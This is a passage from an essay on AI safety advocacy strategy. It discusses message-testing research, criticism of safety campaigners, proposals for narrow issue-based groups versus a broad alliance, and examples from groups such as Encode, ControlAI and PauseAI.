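His criticism does fit some safety advocates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The foundation showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for laws that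 would also reduce AI's gravest risks. It also says that vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide, can raise AI's importance as an issue "regardless of how common they may be".

The test also compared messages only with one another, so it doesn't measure how many people any of them would persuade to act. In focus groups run by the same researchers, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about jobs might therefore worry many people but lead few to call Congress. It might also lead people to demand retraining grants, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

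Ng's charge is wrong about the alliance as a whole, though. Megan Garcia didn't choose chatbots as her subject on the basis of survey results, and nurses complain about hospital software because they have to use it. When many groups each talk about their own problem, they may look to an outsider like one group that keeps changing its story. Testing messages is also normal in politics. The American Infrastructure Alliance, which OpenAI helps to fund, tested more attractive descriptions of data centres on voters in Ohio.

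Ng says he asks whether critics hold a consistent position or promote whatever will sway people at the time. Safety advocates can meet that standard if they are open about their main concern, as Sherman is, and keep supporting an ally's demand after it stops being useful to them. A group that used children in its advertisements and then traded away protections for children in a negotiation would deserve Ng's criticism.

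### Narrow groups and a broad alliance

Leicht recommends many small organisations instead of one big movement, with each speaking for a particular group of people about a particular problem. Artists could campaign on copyright and workers on automation. His model is Encode, which became known for representing young people, partly by working on laws against sexual images of children. A group with a narrow purpose is harder for other causes to take over. If it gets into trouble, the damage is less likely to spread to safety researchers, because the public doesn't think of it as a safety group. The organisations can also work together on bills as they come up.

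In 2026, parents, unions and local campaigners often kept their own organisations and demands, and safety groups worked with them on particular texts and bills. The crowds Leicht worried about have mostly not appeared, at least for existential risk. In March, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and McCoy agrees with Leicht that talk of extinction won't draw large crowds.

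Leicht and McCoy disagree more about who should be in charge. Leicht worries that most people don't know enough about existential risk to contribute usefully, and told Transformer that he has no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else. McCoy thinks the people whom AI already harms should lead, because they will fight hardest. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship and grew up in India, adds that a small group of similar people is unlikely to find solutions that work for everyone else.

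Leicht's plan also has a gap. Artists have a special interest in copyright and parents in chatbots, but superintelligence would threaten everyone, so no narrow group has a particular reason to make it a priority. Somebody still has to raise it in public. In Britain, ControlAI does this by combining the two approaches. It pays for popular videos and also lobbies members of Parliament, with the former Labour MP Luciana Berger leading its campaign in the House of Lords, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

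Another reason to work with existing organisations is that new movements take time to grow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined public pressure with allies in Parliament. But that campaign took 20 years to end Britain's part in the trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery itself. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long. Unions and churches already have members, meeting places and their representatives' phone numbers.
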